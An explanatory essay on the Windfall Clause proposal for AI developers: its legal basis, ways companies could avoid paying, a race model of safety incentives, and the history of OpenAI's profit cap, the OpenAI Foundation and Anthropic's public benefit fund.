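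O'Keefe and colleagues expected a company that signed the clause to gain goodwill among customers, an advantage in hiring and some protection from hostile politics. One study they cite found that companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility pay 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one. These benefits start at signing, while any payments come much later. The report acknowledges that managers who look after their stockholders should be less willing to sign as a windfall becomes more likely, so a signature is some evidence that the company doesn't expect to pay.

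### Who would receive and spend the money

The company would contract with a distributor, a separate body that receives the money and spends it or passes it on. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three possible distributors without committing to any of them.

One option for distributing the money is a fund run by experts in fields such as public health and economics, who would give grants to whatever projects do the most good per dollar. Several managers would have to approve each grant, and they could not approve grants that mainly benefit their own country. They would live in different countries so that no single government could pressure all of them. Another option is a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. The last would pay teams of specialists to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals, under a supervising board that might include governments, AI companies and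 elected representatives.

In the Dartmouth golf course case, only the attorney general had clear power to object. To address this problem in the expert fund, O'Keefe and colleagues would adopt the law professor Geoffrey Manne's proposal for charities. The fund's charter would give an outside party a contractual right to monitor the fund's managers and sue them if they stray from its purpose.

Each design involves a tradeoff. Experts trying to do the most good per dollar would send most of the money to the poorest countries, but voters elsewhere might then see little reason to defend the arrangement. Equal cash payments are easy to explain and hard to steal, but the charity evaluator GiveWell has found that some health programs do more good for the same money. The report leaves the choice to later negotiation, which gives the company and its lawyers a lot of influence over the result.

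### Whether directors may sign

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that, at least in Delaware, directors can promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars without breaching their duty to the company and its stockholders. Delaware lets corporations give to charity, and goodwill is enough of a benefit to justify a gift. Its courts review such gifts under the business judgment rule, which means that they defer to directors who made an informed and disinterested decision.

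The courts do require a gift to be reasonable in size, and they use as a guide the federal tax rule that lets a company deduct donations of up to 10% of its taxable income. In *Sullivan v. Hammer*, stockholders challenged a company's gift to a museum. The two sides disagreed over whether the gift was 7% of net income or between 15% and 17%, and the court approved it without deciding which figure was right. Under the illustrative function, the company earning 2% of world output would owe about 10.5% of its profit, and one earning 10% would owe about 18%. Those shares are close to the percentages disputed in *Sullivan*.

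The main argument doesn't depend on that comparison, because courts judge a business decision by what directors knew when they made it, and at signing the expected cost is small. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to stock options. In 2005 Facebook, which investors had valued at $100 million earlier that year, granted Mark Zuckerberg options that later brought in over $5.3 billion before tax. With hindsight the pay was absurd for a company of that size, but the grant was reasonable at the time. The stock option comparison supports only early signing, because directors who signed once a windfall was close could not say that the expected cost was low.

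A stockholder who objects to the clause would have about three years from its signing to sue. In *Kahn v. Seaboard Corp.*, stockholders complained in 1990 about a shipping contract from 1986, and the court held that each new payment under an old contract is not a new wrong. If the same rule covers a Windfall Clause, investors who buy stock years later, when the windfall profits arrive, will be too late to challenge it. O'Keefe and colleagues also doubt that a court would block the payments, because judges are reluctant to take away the contract rights of an innocent third party, which here is the distributor.

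The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but no court has ruled on a promise of this kind, and the report concedes that judges might treat such a novel contract differently. OpenAI and Anthropic would have an easier case than the one the report considered, because both now run their businesses as public benefit corporations.

### How a company could avoid paying

Even if directors are free to sign a windfall clause, their successors will have a strong incentive to avoid paying. The simplest way would be to book the profits in another company. O'Keefe and colleagues would prevent this by binding the parent company and counting the profits of all its subsidiaries worldwide, so moving earnings to a foreign subsidiary would not help. Paying out all the profits as dividends first would also fail, because a corporation may pay dividends only from what is left after its debts, and a binding clause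 creates a debt.

Splitting the company is harder to prevent. Suppose the company earning 2% of world output splits into two independent companies of equal size with the same stockholders. Each earns 1% of world output and owes $10.8 billion, so together they owe $21.6 billion instead of $250.8 billion. A rule about subsidiaries would not cover this, because neither company owns the other. The contract would have to apply to every successor and base the payment on their combined profits.

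The company could also sell its technology to a buyer that never signed. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the price would itself count as profit, so the stockholders would gain nothing unless the buyer paid more than the technology was worth to the seller. That reply works if the technology's value is clear at the time of the sale. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of how English courts would treat a breach, describes a more likely case, in which the developer sells or licenses its technology for a lump sum shortly before it becomes extremely valuable. A court won't order the developer to break its contract with a buyer who acted in good faith, so the distributor could claim only damages.

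Delay may be the easiest method, since a company controls how much profit it reports and when. Anthropic had an operating loss in the first nine months of 2026, so it would have owed nothing for that period. A developer could grow very large and still owe nothing by spending whatever it earns on more computing power. O'Keefe and colleagues considered tying the clause to the company's market value instead, which managers can't push down without angering stockholders. But the company might then owe money in a year when it had no profit to pay with.

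The company could also renegotiate the clause, since the two parties to a contract can agree to change it. This might happen quickly if the company's executives chose the people who run the distributor. Schelling saw the same weakness in a bet with a single third party. O'Keefe's preferred remedy is to turn the right to the payments into a security, a financial claim that investors can buy and sell. The company would then have to buy off all of the many holders, who would have their own money at stake.

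Finally, the company could simply refuse to pay and wait for a lawsuit. Let A be the amount it owes, q the chance that a court makes it pay, D the damages if that happens, and L the legal costs. Refusing is cheaper whenever

qD + L < A.

With $250.8 billion at stake and a 90% chance of losing the case, refusing to pay saves the company about $25 billion on average before legal costs. This estimate leaves out damage to the company's reputation, which might be severe, and assumes that the court would award the full sum. The English analysis finds a full award doubtful when the breach comes before the windfall, because judges ignore losses they consider "remote speculation," and a claim that a company is about to earn 1% of the world's income may sound speculative. The sum is much easier to prove once the company has made the profits. The analysis recommends a clause that promises shares instead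 of cash, since courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something unique.

The AI safety researcher Jan Leike argued in a 2020 critique, which Cullen O'Keefe (2022) posted as *Jan Leike*, that a company with $11 trillion in annual profits might rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for a single year. The clause's drafters, working long before any windfall, would be lucky to have $10 million, making the ratio a million to one. Leike put the imbalance at less than a thousand to one in Britain's "McLibel" case, where McDonald's sued two campaigners with almost no money and won.

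The comparison overstates the danger somewhat. A commenter on the post noted that spending more on lawyers has diminishing returns after a point, and that a judge still has to read the contract. The recipients would also have trillions to gain, so they could raise money for a lawsuit. O'Keefe was not much persuaded by the critique and suggested making the company pay the other side's legal fees. These points help only if a single recipient, or a few, have both standing to sue and a reason to do so.

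### Whether the clause would make the race safer

O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the Windfall Clause to spread wealth. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Paolo Bova, Jonas Müller and Benjamin Harack asked whether it could also stop developers from cutting corners on safety. They adapted Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race.

Each company in the model has a capability c, which is how fast it could build the technology with no precautions, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s, and the company with the highest score wins. The winner's s is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave everybody with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each other company gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" toward its rivals. At e = 0 a company doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's victory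 is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose the companies know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by a gap g. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake by dropping its own safety just below s − g. Winning that way is worth about s − g to the runner-up, and losing is worth (1 − e)s. It holds back only if

s − g ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ g/e.

The leader therefore takes precautions only up to s = g/e, the gap divided by the enmity. With a gap of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, s is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%.

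Now let every company promise to give away a share t of the prize if it wins. Let d measure how much the companies dislike seeing money go to those causes, on the same scale as enmity. Losing now costs the runner-up less, because the winner keeps less, so the leader can afford more safety:

s = g(1 − td) / (e(1 − t)), up to a maximum of 1.

If d is 0.2, a promise to give away five-sixths of the prize raises s from 0.2 to 1 and removes the risk of disaster. Although the winner keeps only a small part of the prize, its expected payoff rises from 0.2 to about 0.83 because the prize is now certain to survive.

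Bova and colleagues then asked when companies would join before anyone knows who is ahead. In their main example, with two companies, enmity of 0.5 and capabilities from 0 to 2, both companies gain from promising the entire prize if d is below about 0.42. With five companies, their formula gives a limit of about 0.67. As the number of rivals grows, the gaps between them shrink, safety falls and the clause is needed more, so companies have the most reason to join when the race is most dangerous.

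They also conclude that companies would have no incentive to leave in the middle of the race. Their formulas support this only when the race is close. A leader whose gap is at least as large as e would be perfectly safe without any clause, so the clause only costs it money. In the two-company example, the gap is that large in 56% of the possible draws of capabilities. If both companies have promised everything and d is 0.3, the leader gets 0.7 with the clause and g/e without it. It would therefore prefer no clause whenever the gap exceeds 0.35, which happens in 68% of draws. The trailing company would still want to keep the clause. Bova and colleagues do show that a smaller pledge often suits everyone once the gap is known, but that gives companies a reason to renegotiate, and one that badly wants to do so may try to drop the pledge altogether.

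Several of the assumptions also favor the clause. It takes effect only after every competitor has signed, so one holdout can block it. The winner always pays, a disaster hurts all the companies equally, and there is just one winner and one round. A real developer might face a disaster that mostly harms other people, or rivals in a country whose courts would never enforce the promise.

The results above are for companies that promise most or all of the prize. Under the illustrative function, a company earning 2% of world output would give away only about a tenth of its profit. With a t of about 0.1, the leader in the earlier example raises s from 0.20 to 0.22, and the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 78%. In this model, a clause mild enough for a company to sign would do little for safety, because changing the race would take a far larger pledge than O'Keefe and colleagues thought realistic.

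### Executives who control the giving

In *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, the pseudonymous writer Larks (2023) argues that the clause could make the race worse if the chief executive chooses where the money goes. Without a clause, a chief executive who owns 10% of a company has a claim on 10% of its profits. If the company gives away half its profits, that claim falls to 5%, but the executive also directs the donated 50%. The executive can't spend the donated money on personal luxuries, but someone with strong political views may still value controlling it more than the 5% they gave up. A rival with the opposite views then has more reason to fear losing the race.

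The race model can show the same effect. Bova and colleagues assume that winners and losers dislike the donations equally. Suppose instead that the winner picks the causes and values them as highly as its own profit, while the loser dislikes the donations exactly as much as it dislikes the winner getting rich. The terms in t then cancel, and s returns to g/e, its value when nobody has signed. If the loser dislikes the donations even more, safety falls below its original level.

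A commenter replied that all three distributors in the 2020 report are separate from the company. Larks answered that the criticism was about what attempts to carry out the clause looked like in practice, and that executives would have enormous discretion over how to set up any trust. Larks also doubted that board oversight would help much, because the boards of technology startups are often weak. The objection is fair against any clause that doesn't name the recipient. Larks proposes naming the beneficiaries in advance, ideally the same ones for every company. This would solve most of the problem, but it would also remove one reason an executive might sign.

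A related concern is that investors would invest in companies that hadn't signed, so the more public-spirited developers would fall behind. To address this, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the distributor in shares and letting the company issue new shares with a better claim on the windfall. That protects new investors at the expense of the people the clause is supposed to help. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it can't avoid bad incentives.

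### Taxes and seizure by the state

Governments can already take a share of large profits through taxes. A tax applies to every company, including those that signed nothing, elected representatives decide how to spend the proceeds, and the state has more power to collect than any charity does. O'Keefe and colleagues agree with most of this and say the clause should supplement taxation. Their main argument for the clause is that national taxes mostly benefit the nation that collects them. If the winning company is American, a US tax does nothing for a clerk in Manila who has lost a job to its software, and the Philippine government may be unable to tax the company. A clause could pay people in both countries. Persuading a handful of companies might also be easier than passing a tax on profits that don't exist yet.

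The top rate in the illustrative function is 50% of profit before tax, and US law limits how much of a donation a company can deduct. Larks points out that if a government raised its tax rate far enough, the tax and the clause together could exceed 100% of the company's additional profit. Larks would fix this by basing the clause on profit after tax. O'Keefe and colleagues had suggested releasing the company from part of its promise when the combined burden passes a reasonable limit, though someone would have to decide what is reasonable.

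A government might also take over the company or its technology before the clause pays out. O'Keefe and colleagues think the clause makes this less likely, because other countries would protest at losing their share. They offer an odd precedent from the Belgian Congo, where the mining company Union Minière made a fortune from uranium for the atomic bomb. In 1946, afraid of criticism and nationalization, it offered the colonial government a large check for social welfare. The governor turned it down to avoid drawing attention to the size of the company's profits.

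Foreign protests seem unlikely to stop a state from seizing an AI company if it regards advanced AI as vital to its security. The company's home government would have the most to gain from seizing it and the power to do so, while the countries that stood to lose would mostly be poor and have little influence over that government. The report recommends placing distributors in several stable countries, which protects money the company has already paid but can't make a nationalized company pay more. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the clause depends on the rule of law surviving the arrival of such powerful technology, and that a contract alone can't ensure this.

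### From the clause to the Windfall Trust

No AGI developer appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. In March 2023, Larks knew of no company that had agreed to one and set up a legally binding trust for it, and the EA Forum still described the clause as a "proposed mechanism" in May 2025. The closest measures developers have adopted are OpenAI's cap on its investors' returns, which it has since removed, and later offers such as Anthropic's fund. The English analysis came from a project that was meant to cover seven jurisdictions but was shelved in 2023.

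The clause's advocates turned instead to the body that would receive the money. The Windfall Trust takes its name from a 2020 sketch in which every living person is an equal beneficiary. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes an early plan to set up legal entities to accept payments under a Windfall Clause and provide support worldwide. The planners were considering a Swiss association, a Guernsey trust and a waqf, which is a perpetual endowment under Islamic law. They noted that the structure could deliver a global basic income even if no company reached the clause's profit threshold.

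The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, took up the design in *The Windfall Trust*, which describes a fund that would belong to all of humanity and pay out income, starting with the most economically vulnerable. In late 2024 the institute was turning the project into a separate nonprofit.

That organization's own researchers no longer rely on the clause. Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution* calls the original version "likely insufficient" because companies can shift, hide or reinvest their profits and put off reaching the threshold indefinitely. Cloud providers, chipmakers and companies that replace their own staff with AI could also capture much of the gain. Yelizarova considers three other ways to fund a global dividend: ownership stakes in the companies likely to benefit, payments from large employers as a condition of using advanced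 AI, and taxes on capital or on the productivity gains from AI.

Each has its own difficulty. Ownership stakes are harder to evade than a share of profits, but somebody has to acquire them early and guess correctly where the value will end up. Charging employers for access works only if rival AI developers all impose the same condition. Taxes depend on governments being willing to send money abroad. Yelizarova expects a crisis to make such measures possible and wants a plan ready when it comes. O'Keefe and colleagues, by contrast, wanted companies to commit to the Windfall Clause while a windfall was still remote and nobody had much to lose.

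Yelizarova also compares two existing dividends to show how much the security of a payment depends on recipients' legal right to it. Alaska sends each resident roughly $1,000 to $2,000 a year from its oil revenue, but residents don't own the fund, and the state can cut the payment when its budget is tight. Members of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians receive $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue, and tribal law entitles them to it. A global fund would need a legal entitlement closer to the Cherokee one, but there is no world legislature to enact it.

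By the time of CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown*, the Windfall Trust was a "policy accelerator" that helped governments prepare for AI's economic effects. In *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*, the Trust promises tools to help governments assess scenarios and design responses, and offers to work on preparedness plans for individual countries. OpenAI, one of the companies that a Windfall Clause was meant to bind, now promotes this work. The projects in its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* include national working groups run by the Windfall Trust and a Tax Foundation study of how to tax an economy with less human labor.

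## OpenAI's capped profit and how the cap was removed

In March 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, and capped the total that each investor could take out of it. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit that controlled the partnership, an aim similar to that of the Windfall Clause. OpenAI later loosened this arrangement, then dropped it in October 2025.

### Why a nonprofit took investors

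OpenAI needed the partnership because computing power is expensive. Its researchers had found that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computation, and they expected to need billions of dollars within a few years. Donors rarely give a nonprofit that much, and a nonprofit has no shares to sell. An ordinary company could have raised the money, but its shareholders would have owned whatever AGI earned. OpenAI (2019) called its compromise a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees would get a stake much like one in a startup, but with a limit on their returns. OpenAI expected success to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe them.

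First-round investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in. OpenAI negotiated each cap in advance and expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds, as the risk to investors fell. The first round included the venture firm Khosla Ventures and a charitable foundation. Microsoft, which invested that July, was not part of that round, according to Fortune (2019).

To limit conflicts of interest, OpenAI also allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold a financial interest in the partnership, and only directors without one could vote on payouts. But the caps were terms in private agreements, so OpenAI and its investors could renegotiate them. The public that was supposed to benefit had no part in those talks, and its main protection was a state attorney general's willingness to object. OpenAI had warned in 2019 that it might update the structure "as the world changes."

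### When a 100-fold cap starts to matter

Suppose an investor put $10 million into the first round. The most they could ever receive was $1 billion. How large OpenAI had to become before that limit cost them anything depends on the price they paid. Let V₀ be the value of the company when they invested, m their multiple, and d the fraction of their original share that they still have after OpenAI brings in new investors. The cap takes something from them only when the company's value V satisfies

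V > m × V₀ / d.

If OpenAI was worth $1 billion at the time, the $10 million bought 1% of it. Without dilution, the cap would have no effect until OpenAI was worth $100 billion. If later rounds halved the investor's share, the threshold would rise to $200 billion. At $300 billion, the remaining 0.5% would be worth $1.5 billion. The investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $500 million.

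TechCrunch wrote in 2019 that it was understandable that some people thought the structure was "limited" in name only. The complaint was reasonable on these numbers, but OpenAI then grew faster than almost anyone expected. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026) put its value at $852 billion. At that value, a 100-fold cap would reduce the returns of anyone who had invested when the company was worth less than $8.5 billion, or less than $2.8 billion if dilution had since cut their share to a third.

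A lower multiple doesn't necessarily make a cap stricter. Someone who invests when the company is worth $15 billion, with a sevenfold cap, reaches the cap when it is worth $105 billion, about the same point as the investor with a 100-fold cap in the example. As OpenAI grew, multiples had to fall just to keep the cap at the same company value.

### The claims ahead of the nonprofit

More detail about the caps emerged in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Under the 2023 terms, each holder had a "target redemption amount," the most it could receive. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that these amounts totaled $275 billion. Microsoft's was $92 billion, roughly seven times its investment of about $13 billion (Bloomberg, *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment*,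 2026). That multiple fits Altman's remark in 2021 that the cap was by then in "single digits."

The nonprofit had its own target of $6.08 billion, which was 100 times the value the agreement assigned to the intellectual property it had contributed ($60.8 million). If OpenAI paid all holders in proportion to their targets, the nonprofit would receive about 2 cents of each dollar until everyone's target was met, at a total of $275 billion. After that, the nonprofit would receive everything.

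David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, questioned whether Microsoft's contribution was worth 15 times the nonprofit's. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied that the return could have been zero or negative. Both points are fair, but the comparison leaves out the nonprofit's most valuable asset, its right to everything above $275 billion, whose value depended on that threshold not changing.

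### A cap that grew by 20% a year

OpenAI said in 2019 that it expected lower multiples for later investors, but did not say that existing investors' caps would rise. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites 2023 reports in The Information and The Economist that the cap would increase by 20% a year from 2025, and notes that OpenAI had not acknowledged the change.

Evidence at the trial supported those reports, at least for Microsoft. According to GeekWire, a footnote in a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board gave the same rate and start date, and Nadella confirmed the memo's figures. Luciano-Adams reports that the target would also rise with inflation. Musk's attorney told the court that the 20% increases would more than double the $92 billion in under four years, which is possible only if the increases compound.

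Leaving inflation aside, a 100-fold cap after n yearly increases becomes

100 × 1.2ⁿ.

The cap would be about 619 times the investment after ten increases and 3,834 times after twenty. The investor who put in $10 million could then receive up to $6.2 billion after ten increases, or $38 billion after twenty. If the same rate applied to every holder and OpenAI paid nothing out in the meantime, the $275 billion ahead of the nonprofit would grow to $1.7 trillion after ten increases and $10.5 trillion after twenty.

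The increases made the investors' claims grow like a debt at 20% interest. If OpenAI's value grew by less than 20% a year, it would fall further behind the cap every year, however profitable it became. Delay would also cost the nonprofit money, and delay was likely. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, an article in the AI newsletter Obsolete, cites a projection that OpenAI would burn $115 billion in cash through 2029. By the end of that year, five increases would have raised the $275 billion to $684 billion. OpenAI had therefore made the cap much weaker, without any public announcement, before it proposed to remove it.

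### The AGI exclusion in Microsoft's contract

OpenAI also excluded AGI from its 2019 deal with Microsoft, which made Microsoft its preferred partner for selling technology that fell short of AGI. The nonprofit could therefore decide whether anyone should sell AGI. Altman told a US Senate committee in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern."

The exclusion gave OpenAI and Microsoft opposite interests in how AGI was defined. OpenAI could cut off its largest investor by declaring that it had reached AGI, so Microsoft had reason to want a definition that was hard to meet. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the changes in wording. OpenAI's public definition was the one in its Charter, but the 2023 agreement used a financial test, according to reporting by The Information that Willison quotes.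 Under that test, OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, which came to about $100 billion.

A profit figure is easier to check than "most economically valuable work," although judging whether a system can generate that profit still requires some forecasting. But the figure tied the exclusion to the profit cap, so Microsoft would lose its rights only once OpenAI's systems could generate enough profit to pay the early investors everything they were allowed to earn. A system might outperform people at most jobs and still not count as AGI if competition kept its profits low.

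In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. They also extended Microsoft's license for models and products, including post-AGI models, to 2032. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that it was unclear how the panel would work or what definition of AGI it would use. An AGI declaration could still end Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue, and its access to confidential research methods, which would otherwise run to 2030.

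Accounts differ on when Microsoft first gained rights to AGI. Musk's attorney told the court it was in 2023. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the same hearing, says the 2025 restructuring added them. The 2025 date fits better with the companies' announcements.

The deal changed again on April 27, 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that its license would no longer be exclusive and that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress," up to a total cap. GeekWire cites a report that the cap is $38 billion. *OpenAI to Save $97 Billion Through 2030 in Latest Microsoft Deal* (Muppidi and Holmes) says the payments could have reached $135 billion without the cap.

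Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. He is right about the license and the payments, which no longer depend on AGI. The rule on research methods may still apply, since Microsoft did not mention it or the panel in April, but it expires by 2030 anyway. OpenAI benefited from the change because it can now sell through any cloud provider and may owe Microsoft far less. But the exclusion no longer serves its original purpose, which was to let a nonprofit keep AGI off the market.

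### From capped returns to ordinary shares

Investors pressed for a simpler structure as OpenAI raised larger sums in 2024 and 2025. According to Obsolete, OpenAI told California's attorney general that "many potential investors" had turned down its recent funding rounds because of its nonprofit governance. That objection concerned control of the company, not the cap. Those who did invest had reportedly won the right to take back $26.6 billion if OpenAI missed certain deadlines for restructuring. OpenAI had in effect made a new commitment that conflicted with its old one, and this one carried a financial penalty that investors had reason to enforce.

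Altman argued for ordinary shares in a letter to employees that OpenAI (2025) published in May. He said OpenAI would need hundreds of billions of dollars to supply AI to everyone, and perhaps eventually trillions. He wrote that the capped structure had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but no longer did in a world with many successful AGI companies. He seems to think competition will stop any one company from earning the enormous profits the cap was designed to capture.

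If so, the caps would have cost investors little, and investors would have had little reason to want them removed. Obsolete makes this objection, and takes the effort to remove the caps as a sign that investors saw a real chance of reaching them. Another possible reason for removing them is that separately negotiated caps are awkward for a company that wants to list its shares. Still, the caps were within reach when OpenAI restructured, since it was worth about $500 billion, well above the $275 billion due to all holders under the 2023 terms. Investors paying that price may already have assumed that the caps would be removed.

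Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago who opposed the restructuring, argued that a cap of 100 times the money invested hardly limits fundraising. That is true of the first round, but a company that offers later investors much lower multiples may have more trouble, especially when its rivals offer no cap.

OpenAI completed the recapitalization on October 28, 2025. Its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and all holders exchanged their capped interests for ordinary stock. Microsoft, which could have blocked the change, received a stake of about 27% that OpenAI valued at $135 billion. The attorneys general of California and Delaware imposed conditions on control and safety but did not require OpenAI to keep the caps.

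### The nonprofit's stake and warrant

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion at the time. It also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later at a set price. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation will receive additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the number of shares increases the further the price exceeds that level. Tenfold growth over 15 years is 16.6% a year. If OpenAI issued no new shares, that growth would make the company worth about $5 trillion.

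The table below compares what the nonprofit would receive under the old caps and under its 26% stake. It assumes that OpenAI pays out its full value all at once, that holders share the first payments in proportion to their targets, and that the 2023 targets cover all holders. It leaves out the warrant, inflation adjustments and any dilution of the Foundation's shares.

| Total paid to all holders | Caps at their 2023 level | Caps after 15 yearly increases | 26% stake |
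|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion | $52 billion |
| $500 billion | $231 billion | $11 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $731 billion | $22 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $0.9 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $30.9 trillion | $30.6 trillion | $26.8 trillion | $8.0 trillion |

With the caps at their 2023 level, the nonprofit does better under the old arrangement once the total passes $363 billion. After the caps have increased 15 times, the total must pass $5.6 trillion. The nonprofit gets much more from its stake if OpenAI is a moderate success or takes a long time to pay out, but much more from the old arrangement if OpenAI becomes larger than any company in history.

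The last row comes from Obsolete, which applied the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI might be worth and of OpenAI's share. Obsolete calculates that Microsoft would have received less than 1% of such a company if the target had stayed at $92 billion. Seven yearly increases in the target would have raised Microsoft's share above 1%, and fifteen would have raised it to nearly 5%. The nonprofit would still have received most of the money.

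The warrant narrows the gap at high valuations by an unknown amount. Obsolete cites a report in The Information that the warrant could yield stock worth hundreds of billions of dollars if OpenAI's value reached $5 trillion. Together with the $1.3 trillion stake, that would exceed what the nonprofit would have received under the old caps after 15 increases, but not under the caps at their 2023 level. If OpenAI were worth $30.9 trillion, the warrant would have to yield almost $19 trillion to close the gap.

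New share issues, however, dilute existing holders. Without OpenAI's latest funding rounds, Microsoft would have held 32.5% instead of 27%. Testimony in May 2026 put the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion when the company was worth $852 billion. A 26% stake would have been worth $222 billion, so the Foundation may already own less than the 26% it started with.

### Whether the nonprofit got a fair price

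Critics say the Foundation gave up far more than it received. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argues that the Foundation had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. Transformer reports that, by this reckoning, a fair exchange would have left it with more than half of the shares. Mowshowitz also thinks that control was worth 20–40% of the company before counting any profits.

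Not For Private Gain, a group of former employees and advocates who had opposed the plan, is more measured in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The group acknowledges that $130 billion is a large improvement on the $30 billion reportedly under discussion that January. It would be pleased if the stake and warrant together matched the expected value of what the nonprofit gave up, but it thinks this is unlikely. OpenAI had disclosed neither the warrant's terms nor the details of the caps, so outsiders could not do the full calculation.

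They also worry that a warrant tied to tenfold growth within 15 years gives the Foundation a reason to favor speed over caution. The old structure had a version of this problem too, because the nonprofit would have received every dollar above the caps, and the caps rose each year, which penalized delay. The other investors' incentives did change. As ordinary shareholders, they always have a financial reason to push for more profit, whereas under the caps they would have had none after reaching the limit.

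OpenAI replies that the board was counseled by independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. It also says that the stake and warrant make the Foundation the likely "single largest long-term beneficiary" of its success. In *Built to benefit everyone*, board chair Taylor (2025) gives the more practical reason that the nonprofit now has access to major resources before AGI arrives. The old residual might have paid nothing for decades, or ever.

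At the company's value at the time, it is hard to judge with confidence whether the price was fair. One 20% increase would have raised the $275 billion to $330 billion by the end of 2025. If OpenAI had then paid out $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received about $177 billion, more than its $130 billion stake. But this calculation leaves out the claims of everyone who invested after the 2023 agreement. If those claims came to more than about $47 billion, the stake was worth more than the nonprofit would have received under the cap. They may well have, since SoftBank alone still had $22.5 billion to pay in when the restructuring went through.

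The critics have a stronger case about the extreme outcomes. OpenAI created the cap in case AGI made a few investors extremely rich, and if that happens, the Foundation will probably receive trillions of dollars less than it would have under the old terms. A board might reasonably give up a remote chance of trillions for $130 billion now, but that is an odd choice for a nonprofit whose mission assumes that AGI will arrive. OpenAI has never published the figures that would show how its advisers weighed the two options.

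### What the Foundation owns and gives away

The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million. By the end of the year it held $167 billion, made up of $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. The New York Times obtained a tax filing with these figures, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes its report. The share rights are presumably the warrant. If so, the filing gives the warrant's value for the first time, about a fifth of the value of the equity stake, but still not the number of shares it could bring. The Foundation is the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets.

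When OpenAI restructured, it announced that the OpenAI Foundation would commit $25 billion to health and "AI resilience." The health work includes open datasets and funding for scientists. AI resilience means technical work to reduce the risks of AI, much as the cybersecurity industry protects banks and power grids. OpenAI gave no timetable for the spending.

The Foundation's actual giving has been much smaller so far, with about $41 million awarded to more than 200 organizations in 2025. Comparing that with $167 billion is a little unfair, because the Foundation received its shares late in the year. But it also had very few staff. Nadella testified that he knew of no full-time employees there before March 2026.

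Giving has since picked up. In the eight months to early December 2026, the Foundation approved $1 billion in grant commitments and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese finance site 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). At that rate it would take almost 17 years to commit $25 billion. The OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, so it is not covered by the US law that generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year. If it were covered, 5% of $167 billion would be over $8 billion a year.

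Nearly all of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is stock in OpenAI, which has not yet listed its shares. To give away large sums, the Foundation must find buyers for that stock, and each sale reduces its claim on OpenAI's future earnings.

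## Share pledges and public funds offered by the companies

On October 18, 2026, a month before it listed its shares, Anthropic announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which was to start with 5% of the company's shares and might receive more as the company grew. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund might make large donations to established nonprofits or pay money directly to "specific populations." The company gave the example of job insecurity, which many workers may face even if AI creates enormous wealth, and thought the $200 million it had already promised for this problem might not be enough.

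OpenAI's shares for the public belong to a separate nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Anthropic holds its shares for the public in a limited liability company that it wholly owns.

### What Anthropic has transferred

Anthropic put 846,840,960 shares into the fund, or 5% of its stock on June 30, counting every option and convertible security as a share. At the $83 price of its public offering in November (Anthropic, 2026), they were worth about $70.3 billion. The company issued many new shares in that offering, so the fund now holds about 4.7% of a business valued at $1.5 trillion. The fund's shares carry a claim on profits but no voting rights.

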